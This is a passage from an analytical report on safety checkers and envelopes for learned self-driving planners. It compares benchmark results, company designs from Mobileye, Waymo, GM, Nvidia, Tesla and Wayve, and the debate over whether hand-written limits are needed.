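The guard helped the model where it was weak and hindered it where it was strong. The published 15% improvement is relative, and the success rate on unfamiliar objects rose by 10.6 percentage points. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, but this is weaker evidence because over 300 runs it would be a drop from about 14 collisions to 10.

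With the guard, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and more runs timed out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score is unfair to cautious systems because it treats a stalled car much like a crashed one. They have a point, but a car stopped in live traffic is also a hazard. The guard can only restrict the model's commands. When the model drove into the oncoming lane, no permitted command would get the car out, so it stopped there.

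Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not report how many interventions were unnecessary or how much latency the guard adds. The losses on familiar routes give a rough idea of the number of unnecessary interventions. The researchers ran the guarded model themselves but took the unguarded model's scores from a public leaderboard, so different test conditions may also explain part of the difference.

### Argus and the cost of a needless takeover

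*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures. Its system watches for three hazards: an imminent collision, a red light or stop sign that the car is about to ignore, and a stalled car. It predicts everyone's movements three seconds ahead and enlarges their outlines as the prediction gets less certain. When it detects a hazard often enough, a fallback takes over, plans a way around obstacles and sets the speed with IDM. The model regains control only after several consecutive checks find no hazard.

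Wang and colleagues wrapped Argus around three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD. On Bench2Drive, the models' average success rate rose from about 15% to 37%, and collisions per kilometre fell by half. Argus also raised the success rate of Apollo, a modular driving system, from 13% to 37%. The headline 150% improvement in driving score is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on Bench2Drive with a 247% gain on 20 long routes. The models' scores on those routes were so close to zero that UniAD's rise from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100 counts as a fourfold improvement. None of the models completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus.

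Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came at most three seconds before a violation. By that measure, Argus caught 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were needless. With exact object positions from the simulator, 31% were still needless, so most of the false alarms come from the prediction and the rules rather than the sensing. In a smaller test with UniAD, taking over at the first sign of a hazard caught every violation, but 70% of the takeovers were needless.

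The check takes about 365 milliseconds per frame, nearly all of it to build a view of the scene from the cameras. When given exact positions, it takes 4 milliseconds. In a moving car, the delay adds to the car's response time, although Wang and colleagues consider it harmless because the check runs alongside the driving model, which is slower still. The chosen setting requires at least four alarms in the last five checks, and four checks take about 1.5 seconds. At 20 m/s, with a 1.5-second response time, the RSS formula would require a gap of about 72 metres behind the van.

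Wang and colleagues also claim a formal guarantee that, if perception is accurate, Argus detects every hazard of the three kinds and its fallback never runs into a vehicle ahead. Their results fit poorly with this, because the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive even with exact positions. Either many of these collisions fall outside the guarantee, or its assumptions often fail. The braking rate of 20 m/s² assumed in the fallback's car-following formula looks particularly doubtful, since Intel puts the limit for modern cars at about 12 m/s².

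On Bench2Drive, the only test both teams used, Argus more than doubled the success rate of models that mostly failed, while the five-rule guard lowered the success rate of a model that almost always succeeded. This fits the earlier calculation that a checker becomes more of a burden as the planner improves. But the two systems also differ in what they can do when they intervene. The fallback in Argus can steer around an obstacle or get a stalled car moving again, and the guard can't do either.

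### Building safety into the planner

DriveSafer builds most of its safety measures into the planner. Sural and Rajkumar started from DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model, and added training penalties for paths that leave the road, come too close to other road users or change acceleration abruptly. They also added a small network that predicts where other road users will go.

While the car is driving, DriveSafer produces variations of the model's preferred path, with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions, and adds the model's second and third choices. It scores all of them using the map and the predicted movements, and picks the safest. This second stage is a set of explicit rules, so the design isn't a pure alternative to an envelope. However, it has no way to reject all the candidates, so if every one is dangerous, the car follows the least dangerous.

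Catastrophic failures, Sural and Rajkumar's term for test cases that scored zero, fell 48%, from 653 to 340 of NAVSIM's 12,146 cases. Nearly all of the gain came from staying on the road. Cases in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the no-collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. That makes sense, because a map shows where the road ends but not what other drivers will do. Sural and Rajkumar did not test the new training and the choice among candidates separately, so the result doesn't show whether it is better to train a planner to be safe or to enforce safety afterwards.

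### What the scores leave out

In nuPlan and interPlan, the planner, the checker and the scoring all use the same recorded object positions, so the checker can never miss an object that is really there. Argus gives some idea of how much perception errors matter. On Bench2Drive, the three models averaged a 45% success rate with exact positions and 37% with camera perception. That gap reflects only the errors of one camera network in simulated streets.

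The simulated traffic is also easier to predict than real traffic. By default, nuPlan's reactive drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, which rewards a planner for pushing in, and they ignore vehicles in a neighbouring lane, even one about to merge with theirs. Hallgarten and colleagues state that their assertive drivers are meant to vary the test, and that simulating realistic traffic remains an open research problem. The test is easier for a checker that assumes everyone will keep their speed and direction, because simulated drivers mostly do.

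The rules also overlap with the scores. Argus checks for the same three kinds of event that its evaluation counts as violations, and Mosaic rejects at-fault collisions, which nuPlan scores as zero. This overlap is reasonable because the check is meant to prevent collisions, but the evaluation misses any harm caused by the rules that the score does not count. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind, a score based on at-fault collisions may not count the crash. In every case described here, the team that built the system also ran the evaluation.

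These tests also cover very little driving. Val14 totals 4.7 hours, so a planner that completed it without a collision could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of one collision every hour and a half in such scenes. Fail2Drive's routes with unfamiliar objects total 22 kilometres. The scenes are deliberately harder than ordinary driving, so failures show up sooner, but this also means nobody can convert them into a failure rate per hour on the road.

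False alarms are just as hard to measure. Mosaic's run on Val14 had 166,806 time steps. The earlier example allowed one false alarm in 360 million checks, and at that rate a team would need more than 2,000 sets of scenes that size to expect one.

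## What Mobileye, Waymo, Nvidia, GM and Tesla have built

Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, while the Val14 benchmark contains only 4.7 hours of driving. A commercial fleet therefore meets situations that no benchmark contains, and regulators and newspapers can count its crashes. The checkers inside these cars are harder to judge, because most descriptions come from company blogs, product pages and investor calls, and crash counts reflect the planner, sensors and remote staff as well as the checker.

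### Mobileye: fixed distances and a learned planner

Mobileye calls its design "compound AI", meaning a system that combines several learned and hand-written parts instead of relying on one network. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, and assigns one or more AI models to each. RSS is one of the hand-written parts, because Mobileye thinks a car doesn't need to learn the safety principles in RSS. The sensing part uses cameras, radar, lidar and the company's crowdsourced map, and the Guardian scheme checks lane predictions.

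On an earnings call in January 2026, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, described a further division between a fast layer and a slow one (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). The fast layer runs dozens of times a second on the car's own hardware, handles steering, braking and lane keeping, and is responsible for immediate safety. By this division, RSS belongs in the fast layer. The slow layer interprets unusual scenes and changes the planner's priorities, for example so that the car avoids overtaking or yields more readily, but it never issues a steering or braking command.

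Suppose the slow layer recognises the end of the school day from double-parked cars and children on the pavement. The planner computes trajectories as before but now favours those that give way. The minimum gap behind the van is still 40.4 metres. If the slow layer misreads the scene, the car may drive inconsiderately or too cautiously, but it must still keep its minimum distances.

Shashua therefore says that the slow layer is not safety-critical and could in principle run on heavier computers, even in the cloud. One of his own examples makes this doubtful. When a police officer blocks a lane and signals the car to wait, the fast layer keeps the car from hitting the officer, but only the slow layer recognises the signal as an order. If the officer is holding traffic back from a collapsed road around a bend, a car that misses the signal can pass him at a safe distance and drive onto the collapsed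 road. A slow layer in the cloud would also be vulnerable to network failures like the one Axios reported during the San Francisco power cut.

Mobileye trains its planner in simulation with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated road users act at once and affect one another. Shashua claims that this can produce a billion hours of training overnight, which would take, for example, 100,000 simulations running for ten hours at 1,000 times real speed. A billion hours is about the amount of road testing that RSS and the vote of three subsystems were meant to avoid. But training hours don't test the planner, and simulated drivers may not react as people do.

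Outside evidence supports one part of this design. The computer scientists who rebuilt RSS in KeYmaera X proved its lengthwise rule, but not its sideways rule or the software in Mobileye's cars. Mobileye's head in Japan told Toyo Keizai's *｢後発の利を生かし､27年に北米でロボタクシーを走らせる｣* that about 90% of the cars with five stars from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, use the company's technology. Those ratings concern cars with a human driver, so they provide little evidence about an envelope that has to work without one.

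Mobileye now plans to launch driverless service later and through more routes. In October 2025, Mobileye (2025) was preparing to commercialise driverless robotaxis from 2026. It also expected to remove the safety driver that year, starting in the United States, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility company, is testing electric ID. Buzz vans in Los Angeles with human operators aboard. It plans to use more than 100 vans during the test phase and offer rides through Uber from late 2026, according to Volkswagen Group. In June 2026, Mobileye announced its own service for 2027, according to Popa's (2026) *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*. Mobileye (2026) lists that service alongside MOIA and the vehicle maker Holon as routes to market.

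Until one of these services runs without operators, Mobileye will have no driverless passenger record to compare with Waymo's. Its technology is in more than 230 million cars, but their drivers can correct its mistakes. The company may also change direction under new leadership. At the end of October 2026, it had not named a successor to Shashua, who co-wrote the RSS paper, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026).

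### Waymo's validation layer

The network that proposes Waymo's trajectories has three parts, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and embeddings, which are learned numerical representations. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

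A separate layer on board then verifies the trajectory. In December, Waymo called this layer "rigorous" but did not explain how it worked. In August 2026, Waymo added that the layer is "AI-based". It checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

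Waymo's descriptions fit two ways of combining learning with hard limits. A few lines of code can calculate and enforce a stopping distance, but traffic law needs interpretation first. The duty to stop for a school bus is fixed, but a network has to judge whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its stop arm is out. In the first arrangement, the network would supply only that judgement and a fixed rule would forbid passing, so engineers could verify the rule and measure the network's errors separately. In the second, a trained network would grade the whole trajectory, and the layer would reject any plan whose estimated risk was too high. The rejection would be final, but nobody could write a proof for this limit like the one for RSS.

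The layer also seems to depend on the model that it checks. The decoder outputs what Waymo calls "signals for trajectory validation" along with the trajectory, and Waymo says the model's explicit objects and road elements make validation possible while the car drives. Neither post describes a separate set of sensors for the layer. If the encoder misses a barrier, the planner may plan a path into it, and the validation layer may have no data showing that it is there. The posts also don't explain what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

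Waymo uses another AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving in recordings and simulations. The Critic helps engineers see where the car fails, but it works offline, so it is not part of the envelope. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework". However, Waymo develops the driving models, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, the large network from which it trains smaller ones for each task. If that model had learned to treat a ramp-closure sign as unimportant, the car could drive past the sign and the Critic could rate the drive as normal.

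Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but it also had more cars on the road. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. By comparison, holders of California permits logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, about 4.2 million of them driverless. These records support the view that Waymo's whole system drives safely on ordinary streets, but it isn't possible to tell from them how much of that safety comes from the validation layer, because no comparable fleet runs without it.

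### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo returned to freeways in July 2026, after the recall over closed construction zones, and expanded its California service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed, active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding traffic back in what is known as a traffic break. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) gives both dates.

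Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The department called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into zones where people were working. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

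Distance rules would probably have allowed both manoeuvres, since a car can keep a safe gap from everything around it while driving in a closed lane or overtaking a slow patrol car. But the law forbids both, and Waymo says its validation layer enforces traffic law. As with the school buses, it is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closed lane and the traffic break, or recognised them and carried on.

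A fleet collects experience quickly, but its cars also share any flaw in their software, as the three cars near Burlingame illustrate. If they met the same cones and signs, whatever misled one could easily mislead all of them.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context". Koopman, who reviewed the RSS formula with Intel, told The New York Times that the order was firmer than earlier responses and that he welcomed it. Their comments are compatible because a car with a low average crash rate can still handle one kind of situation badly. Construction workers face that situation far more often than the average person, so they benefit less from the low average.

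### GM's guardrails

General Motors, which used to own Cruise, published its current design in March 2026. Pratik Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, also uses the term "compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) compares the design with three others: modular systems, purely end-to-end networks, and end-to-end networks with guardrails around them. The last of these is the simplest form of safety envelope. Agarwal considers it an improvement but not enough, because engineers still can't easily trace its decisions or validate it, and it still needs a great deal of training data.

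GM's design adds structure inside the network as well as around it. Shared encoders combine the sensor data, and perception decoders turn the result into tracks of moving objects and a map that people can read. The trajectory generator uses both the decoded objects and the raw embeddings, so it can respond to details that the object list leaves out. Guardrails then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins, and can use the decoded tracks and map to do so. The training signal still runs from the trajectory back into the shared encoders.

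The guardrails can catch errors in the trajectory generator much better than errors in the encoders. If the encoders detect a concrete barrier and the decoder marks it, but the generator plans a path that clips it, the guardrails can reject the path. If the encoders miss the barrier, the decoded map shows open road and the path passes. Suppose 70% of serious errors start in the generator and 30% in the encoders. Even perfect guardrails would then cut serious errors only by a factor of about 3.3. Bansal and colleagues keep processing steps shared with the planner out of their safety layer, but GM's design, as Agarwal describes it, does not.

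Training can give the planner the same blind spot as the guardrails. GM's reinforcement learning uses perception outputs to reward progress and to penalise collisions and boundary violations. If perception consistently overlooks low trailers, a planner that drives into one in training receives no penalty, and the guardrails won't catch the error later. A reward based on the simulator's exact object positions would avoid this flaw, but it could train the planner to rely on information about objects that its own sensors don't detect.

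Agarwal describes a design but gives no test results, so his account isn't evidence that it works. He introduces it as GM's approach to "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves the rare cases to a companion post. If the figure refers to driving time, the other 1% is 36 seconds in every hour. GM plans to base all its products on this one system, from basic driver assistance to privately owned driverless cars, with different capabilities and safety requirements for each.

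### Nvidia's safety checks

Nvidia supplies carmakers and robotaxi companies instead of running a fleet. Its driving model is called Alpamayo, and its safety programme, Halos, covers computers, operating software, testing and certification. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Halos pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". The overview does not name the method used, although Nvidia's own Safety Force Field could provide one. It also does not specify whether the checks run different code on the same computer, use a different computer with the same object list, or have separate perception. Only separate perception would protect against an obstacle that the main perception system missed.

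Nvidia reports more outside assessment than the other companies, though of a different kind. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, has certified the development processes behind Halos, and third parties have assessed some of its safety and cybersecurity elements. Certification of a process gives reason to expect fewer programming mistakes, but it does not cover how often the checks miss a dangerous plan or reject a harmless one. Nvidia also runs a lab that inspects how partners have integrated Halos and issues certificates. These can help a partner seek independent certification, but Nvidia supplies the parts that its lab inspects.

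### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla has moved its planning into a single network, and its cars rely on cameras without lidar. Elluswamy's account of that change covers how the car decides where to go, but doesn't establish whether separate software also limits the network's commands. Even a conventional emergency brake on the car wouldn't establish this, because it could be switched off. Uber's setup switched off the one on the Volvo in the Tempe crash.

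In supervised Teslas, the speed limit is not a fixed bound. In October 2025, Tesla released a driving profile called "Mad Max" that ignores speed limits when the driver selects it, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The driver remains responsible for the car. A robotaxi has no driver, so Tesla's system alone sets the speed.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence consists of three videos from social media and four incidents in the agency's database, with no reported crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition, and it would open a formal investigation only if it accepts. NHTSA estimates that the complaint covers about 1,000 vehicles, but that number may come from Tesla's registrations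 in Texas. Independent counts in June found only a few dozen active cars. Four incidents would be much more worrying among a few dozen cars than among 1,000, and calculating an incident rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove.

A school-zone limit is among the easiest rules to enforce, since software only has to compare the planned speed with a number. A distance rule does not replace it, because such a rule allows any speed on an empty street. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second response needs about 14 metres to stop from 20 miles an hour but 29 metres from 30. It is harder to determine whether the limit applies at that moment, which may depend on the time or on a flashing light. If the allegations are true, Tesla may have no such rule outside the network, or its rule may have received the wrong limit or may allow some speeding. The videos don't show which explanation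 is correct.

Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over if the system fails. NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times. It concerns the process and technical data Tesla used to self-certify that the car meets federal safety standards, which is a narrower question than whether anything outside the network checks the car's plans.

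The British company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole driving task. Its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could not find any details of how it works. In 2024, Wayve wrote about training an "innate safety reflex" and about using simulation to improve the internal representations of an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which can also take in data from other types of sensor. Because these representations are learned, the reflex sounds more like an extra part of the network than a written rule. Understanding AI tentatively compares it to Waymo's sensor fusion module. If the comparison is right, the subsystem helps the car notice hazards sooner but doesn't reject plans, and Wayve's diagram would show no envelope. Wayve, Nissan and Uber plan a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo for late 2026 if regulators approve, according to The Next Web (2026).

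The table sets the designs side by side. Apart from the last column, it rests mainly on what the companies themselves have published.

| Company | What is learned | What checks the plan | What feeds the check | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Perception and planning | RSS, written by hand | Cameras, radar, lidar and a crowdsourced map | Proof of the lengthwise RSS rule, not of the product |
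| Waymo | Perception, prediction, trajectories and some part of the check | A separate AI-based layer that enforces physical limits and traffic law | At least partly the driving model, which uses cameras, lidar and radar | Federal crash data; California's freeway ban |
| Nvidia | The Alpamayo driving model | "Independent safety checks" by an unnamed method | Not specified in the Halos overview | Certified development process; assessments of some elements |
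| GM | Shared encoders, perception and trajectories | Guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins | Tracks and maps decoded from the shared encoders | None cited by Agarwal |
| Tesla | A single network from sensors to driving | The driver in supervised cars; unclear in robotaxis | Unclear; the cars use cameras | Petition on school-zone speeding and Cybercab investigation, both undecided |
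| Wayve | A single network from sensors to driving | Unclear; a "safety expert sub-system" that may itself be learned | Possibly additional types of sensor | Tokyo pilot planned, with no results yet |

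## The dispute over whether learned driving needs hand-written limits

Mobileye and GM keep explicit limits outside the network, Waymo trains part of its checker, and Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as a single network that does nearly everything. Most of the public argument about which design is right comes from executives at these companies, who are defending the designs they sell.

### Why test drives cannot rule out rare failures

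The case for written limits begins with a lemma in the 2017 RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which shows that a dangerous planner can finish a very long test without a fatal crash. Suppose one planner never causes a fatal crash and another causes one every 100 million hours on average, ten times the rate the paper would accept. After 100 million hours of testing, there is about a 37% chance that neither has caused a fatal crash, and then no analysis of the records can tell the planners apart. The paper's requirement that testing start again after every change applies at least as strongly to a learned planner, because retraining a network can change millions of parameters at once.

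Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulation doesn't remove the problem. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator accurately predicts the current planner's crash rate. They then install a new planner that, once in 100 million hours, does something odd that confuses human drivers. The old planner never provoked that reaction, so the simulator could have predicted its crashes perfectly without modelling the reaction.

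Tesla relies heavily on simulation. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a second network that generates camera video in response to the planner's commands, so that engineers can replay old failures with new software. In one case, a Tesla drove too close to a person walking a dog, and the driver intervened. In the replay, the newer software left more room, which is good evidence that Tesla fixed a known failure. Engineers can also insert hazards, such as a car cutting in. Neither test covers odd behaviour that nobody has recorded or thought of.

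A hand-written distance rule doesn't change when engineers retrain the network, so its proof still holds. But the proof covers only the rule. If the new planner passes closer to parked vehicles than the old one, it may take the car into scenes where perception is less reliable, and the engineers would have to test for that.

### Mobileye's argument from bias and variance

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, defend Mobileye's compound design in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains, however much data a model gets, because the model cannot represent the world fully. Variance is the error that arises when a model fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. Forcing a system to describe the road as a list of objects and lanes adds bias, because the list leaves things out, but it reduces variance, so the system needs much less data.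 A single network from cameras to steering avoids that bias, but its developers need enormous amounts of driving data to reduce the variance.

One of their examples is a farm vehicle, which a car's cameras record beside the road far more often than directly ahead. A network trained to list every vehicle learns from these roadside examples, but one trained only to steer learns almost nothing from them because they rarely affect the car's path.

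Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimate how long it takes to reduce the variance with data alone. Suppose a system fails once in a million hours, its maker needs once in 10 million, and a million cars each drive an hour a day. The fleet then has about one failure a day. If the failures come from 1,000 different situations, each arising once in a billion hours, the maker has to fix about 900 of them. They assume that one occurrence is enough to fix a situation permanently, and arrive at about three years. Under these assumptions, it would take longer, because the remaining failures become rarer as the maker fixes them. When 100 situations are left, one occurs only every ten days on average. Adding up the waiting times gives about 2,300 days, or more than six years.

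The result depends almost entirely on how many situations cause the failures. If there were ten, each arising once in 10 million hours, the same fleet would find nine of them in under three weeks. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that nobody knows how the long tail is structured. A larger fleet would also shorten the search. Elluswamy claims that Tesla's cars can supply 500 years of driving a day, about 4.4 million hours. That would cut the six years to about a year and a half, but only if the self-driving system were in control for all of those hours.

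Mobileye noted in a 2024 article that no company had shown that a single network improved by data alone could drive safely without a human. Tesla has since removed the driver from some of its robotaxis, which use a single network, but their driverless record is still too short to show how safe they are.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also object that end-to-end developers still write rules, but in the code that selects training data. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, for example, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data. The selection code can contain mistakes too, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think these may be harder to find than errors in driving code. They also see no reason to learn what a formula already gives exactly, and compare using the formula to a chatbot using a calculator for long multiplication. The comparison works well for stopping distances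 but not for a police officer's hand signals, which nobody has a formula for.

### Waymo's safety bar and the audit after a crash

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company had found that purely end-to-end designs could not reach its "safety bar" in a service of its size. He added that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button.

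His testimony carries weight because Waymo tried the same tools. But the company has not published the bar it set, the tests it ran or how far the pure system fell short, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed by a factor of two or a thousand, or whether a larger network would pass. Axios also observed that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry favour the company with the longest head start.

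A written limit also makes it easier to explain a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if an automated car kills someone, people need to know why, and they doubt that society would accept a statistical answer even if such cars had half as many accidents. With the van, investigators could compare the logged gap of 39 metres with the required 53.1 metres and see when the checker intervened. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could identify a one-second delay that Uber had deliberately programmed, and Uber could remove it.

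Tesla replies that engineers can examine a network too. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can output the positions of vehicles, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and an explanation in words, which engineers compare with the car's action. He also says engineers can attach much of this reasoning during training and detach it in the car. In that case, they would have to produce the explanation after a crash. A network can also output an accurate map of the scene without using that map to steer.

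In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, calls it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that one line of code explains what happened. He is probably right about driving as a whole. But to audit a limit, an auditor only has to determine whether the car broke it, and can do that from a log even if nobody understands why the planner proposed the path.

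### Values that are hard to write down

Elluswamy's favourite example is a large puddle in the car's lane. The car has one rule to stay out of the oncoming lane and another to avoid puddles. Which rule should take priority depends on whether anything is coming, how far the car can see and how deep the water looks. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems". He argues that a network trained on human driving learns how people make them.

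He also shows a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. A modular system would need to detect how the birds' legs were moving and predict from that whether they meant to cross. If the designers leave a cue off the object list, the planner never receives it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) likewise notes that modular systems usually reduce moving objects to 3D boxes. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), Hawke, E and two other Wayve researchers warned that hand-made categories may fail on a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The woman in Tempe was walking a bicycle when Uber's software kept reclassifying her.

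This loss of detail matters most when a rule overrides the network. If the envelope receives only a bounding box for an object in the lane, it can't distinguish a drifting sheet of cardboard from a concrete block, so it brakes for both, even if the network has learned to tell them apart from the camera image.

Another of Elluswamy's examples is weaker than he suggests as an argument against envelopes. A car ahead begins to spin on a slippery road, moving away from the Tesla's path, and the Tesla brakes before the other car hits the barrier. A distance rule would not yet have required braking, but it would not have prevented it either. Elluswamy criticises systems in which rules choose the car's behaviour, whereas an envelope only removes options. An envelope conflicts with the network when the network's choice lies outside the limit, as it would in the puddle example if the envelope forbade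 the oncoming lane.

### Generalisation and the bitter lesson

Kendall mainly argues that every drive contains something new, so a driving system has to handle situations nobody anticipated. As evidence, he says Wayve demonstrated a Nissan to journalists in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Elluswamy similarly claimed in a June talk that Tesla's software first shipped in China without any Chinese training data. These are impressive results for learned planning, but a demonstration can't show how often the system fails, and both companies profit from the claim. Wayve wants to supply many carmakers and says it would be overloaded if it had to build a separate network for each one.

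The argument applies to some rules more than others. The stopping-distance formula works in both Tokyo and London once engineers enter suitable braking values, but rules about lane markings, bus stops and hand signals differ between countries and need rewriting.

Many critics of written rules appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It argues that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but later holds it back, and that general methods which use more computation win in the end. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997 after most researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He doesn't discuss driving, but Understanding AI reports that Tesla and Wayve expect the lesson to favour their designs. George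 Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company Comma, applied it to cars under his online name. In *Where the bitter lesson ends*, geohot (2024) argues that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones, so the code shouldn't either.

Sutton's evidence concerns average performance in tasks where a failure does little harm. A program that loses one game in a thousand is a success, and nobody needed a limit on its worst move. Programmers also wrote the legal moves into the chess programs by hand. A stopping-distance rule is more like those rules than like a grandmaster's advice, although most traffic law is much less exact than the rules of chess.

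The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human knowledge had only moved to other parts of the work, since people still design the network, choose the training method and decide what the labels mean. Tesla's removal of rolling stops is a good example.

The most practical objection to hand-written rules is that they are hard to maintain. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) describes conventional robotaxis as running on thousands of hand-coded rules that cause problems when a car meets a new situation. Elluswamy compares maintaining such rules to whack-a-mole, since fixing one behaviour breaks another. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) argues for a fully trainable system whose complexity grows with its data. Retraining can break old behaviour too, which is one reason Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem. Some changes are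 also easier to make in a rule. Hawke and colleagues list shorter following distances on highly automated roads as an open challenge for learned drivers, because no recorded human driving would demonstrate them. Engineers could shorten the distances in a formula by changing a few numbers.

### A stopped lorry and a police officer

A lorry has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and a police officer beside it is waving traffic past. To pass the lorry, a car has to drive about 40 metres in the oncoming lane, which takes eight seconds at 18 km/h.

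An envelope that forbids crossing a solid line rejects every plan for passing a broken-down lorry that blocks the lane. Engineers can add an exception for blocked lanes, but a lorry waiting at a red light also blocks the lane, so the exception must test whether the lorry is waiting or has broken down. Passing a school bus with its lights flashing must remain forbidden. An officer's signal to cross the line needs another exception, which depends on telling an officer from a road worker and a wave from an order to stop. Six such yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, and engineers have to decide what the car should do in each. No formula can interpret a wave, so a trained network has to supply that condition, and the hand-written rule becomes only as reliable as the network.

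The learned planner can choose the right action directly if its training included enough similar scenes, but that is a lot to require. Waymo uses a model trained with Gemini to interpret officers' hand signals, yet one of its cars tried to pass patrol officers holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Human drivers also cross solid lines to get past parked vans, so a network that imitates them may do so when there is no officer and no clear view.

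Suppose the planner misreads a wave that the officer meant for someone on a side road, and a car is approaching in the oncoming lane, 150 metres away at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The two cars would meet after just under eight seconds. RSS has no rule about the line, but with the values used earlier for oncoming traffic it requires 52 metres between the cars, and the gap would shrink below that after about five seconds. A checker that tests the whole manoeuvre rejects it before the car pulls out, but one that looks only one second ahead lets the car go and then stops it beside the lorry, facing the other car in the oncoming lane.

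If the officer has in fact stopped the oncoming traffic and the first vehicle is standing 60 metres away, the distance rule requires a gap of about 8 metres. The car finishes the manoeuvre 20 metres short of that vehicle, so the rule allows it. The line rule would have blocked the car in both cases, whereas the distance rule blocks it only when the oncoming car is moving. The distance rule can also be applied without any information about the officer.

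The distance rule's weakness is that it would also let the car drive past an officer who was ordering it to stop. Limiting physical distance prevents some of the network's mistakes about people but cannot replace its ability to interpret their behavior. Elluswamy's criticism is therefore much stronger against the line rule than against the distance rule.

### What 271 million miles can prove

Since 2017, driverless cars have driven far enough to test part of the lemma's pessimistic conclusion. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts its true death rate below 3/*n* per mile with 95% confidence, because a fleet with a rate of 3/*n* would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of recording no deaths.

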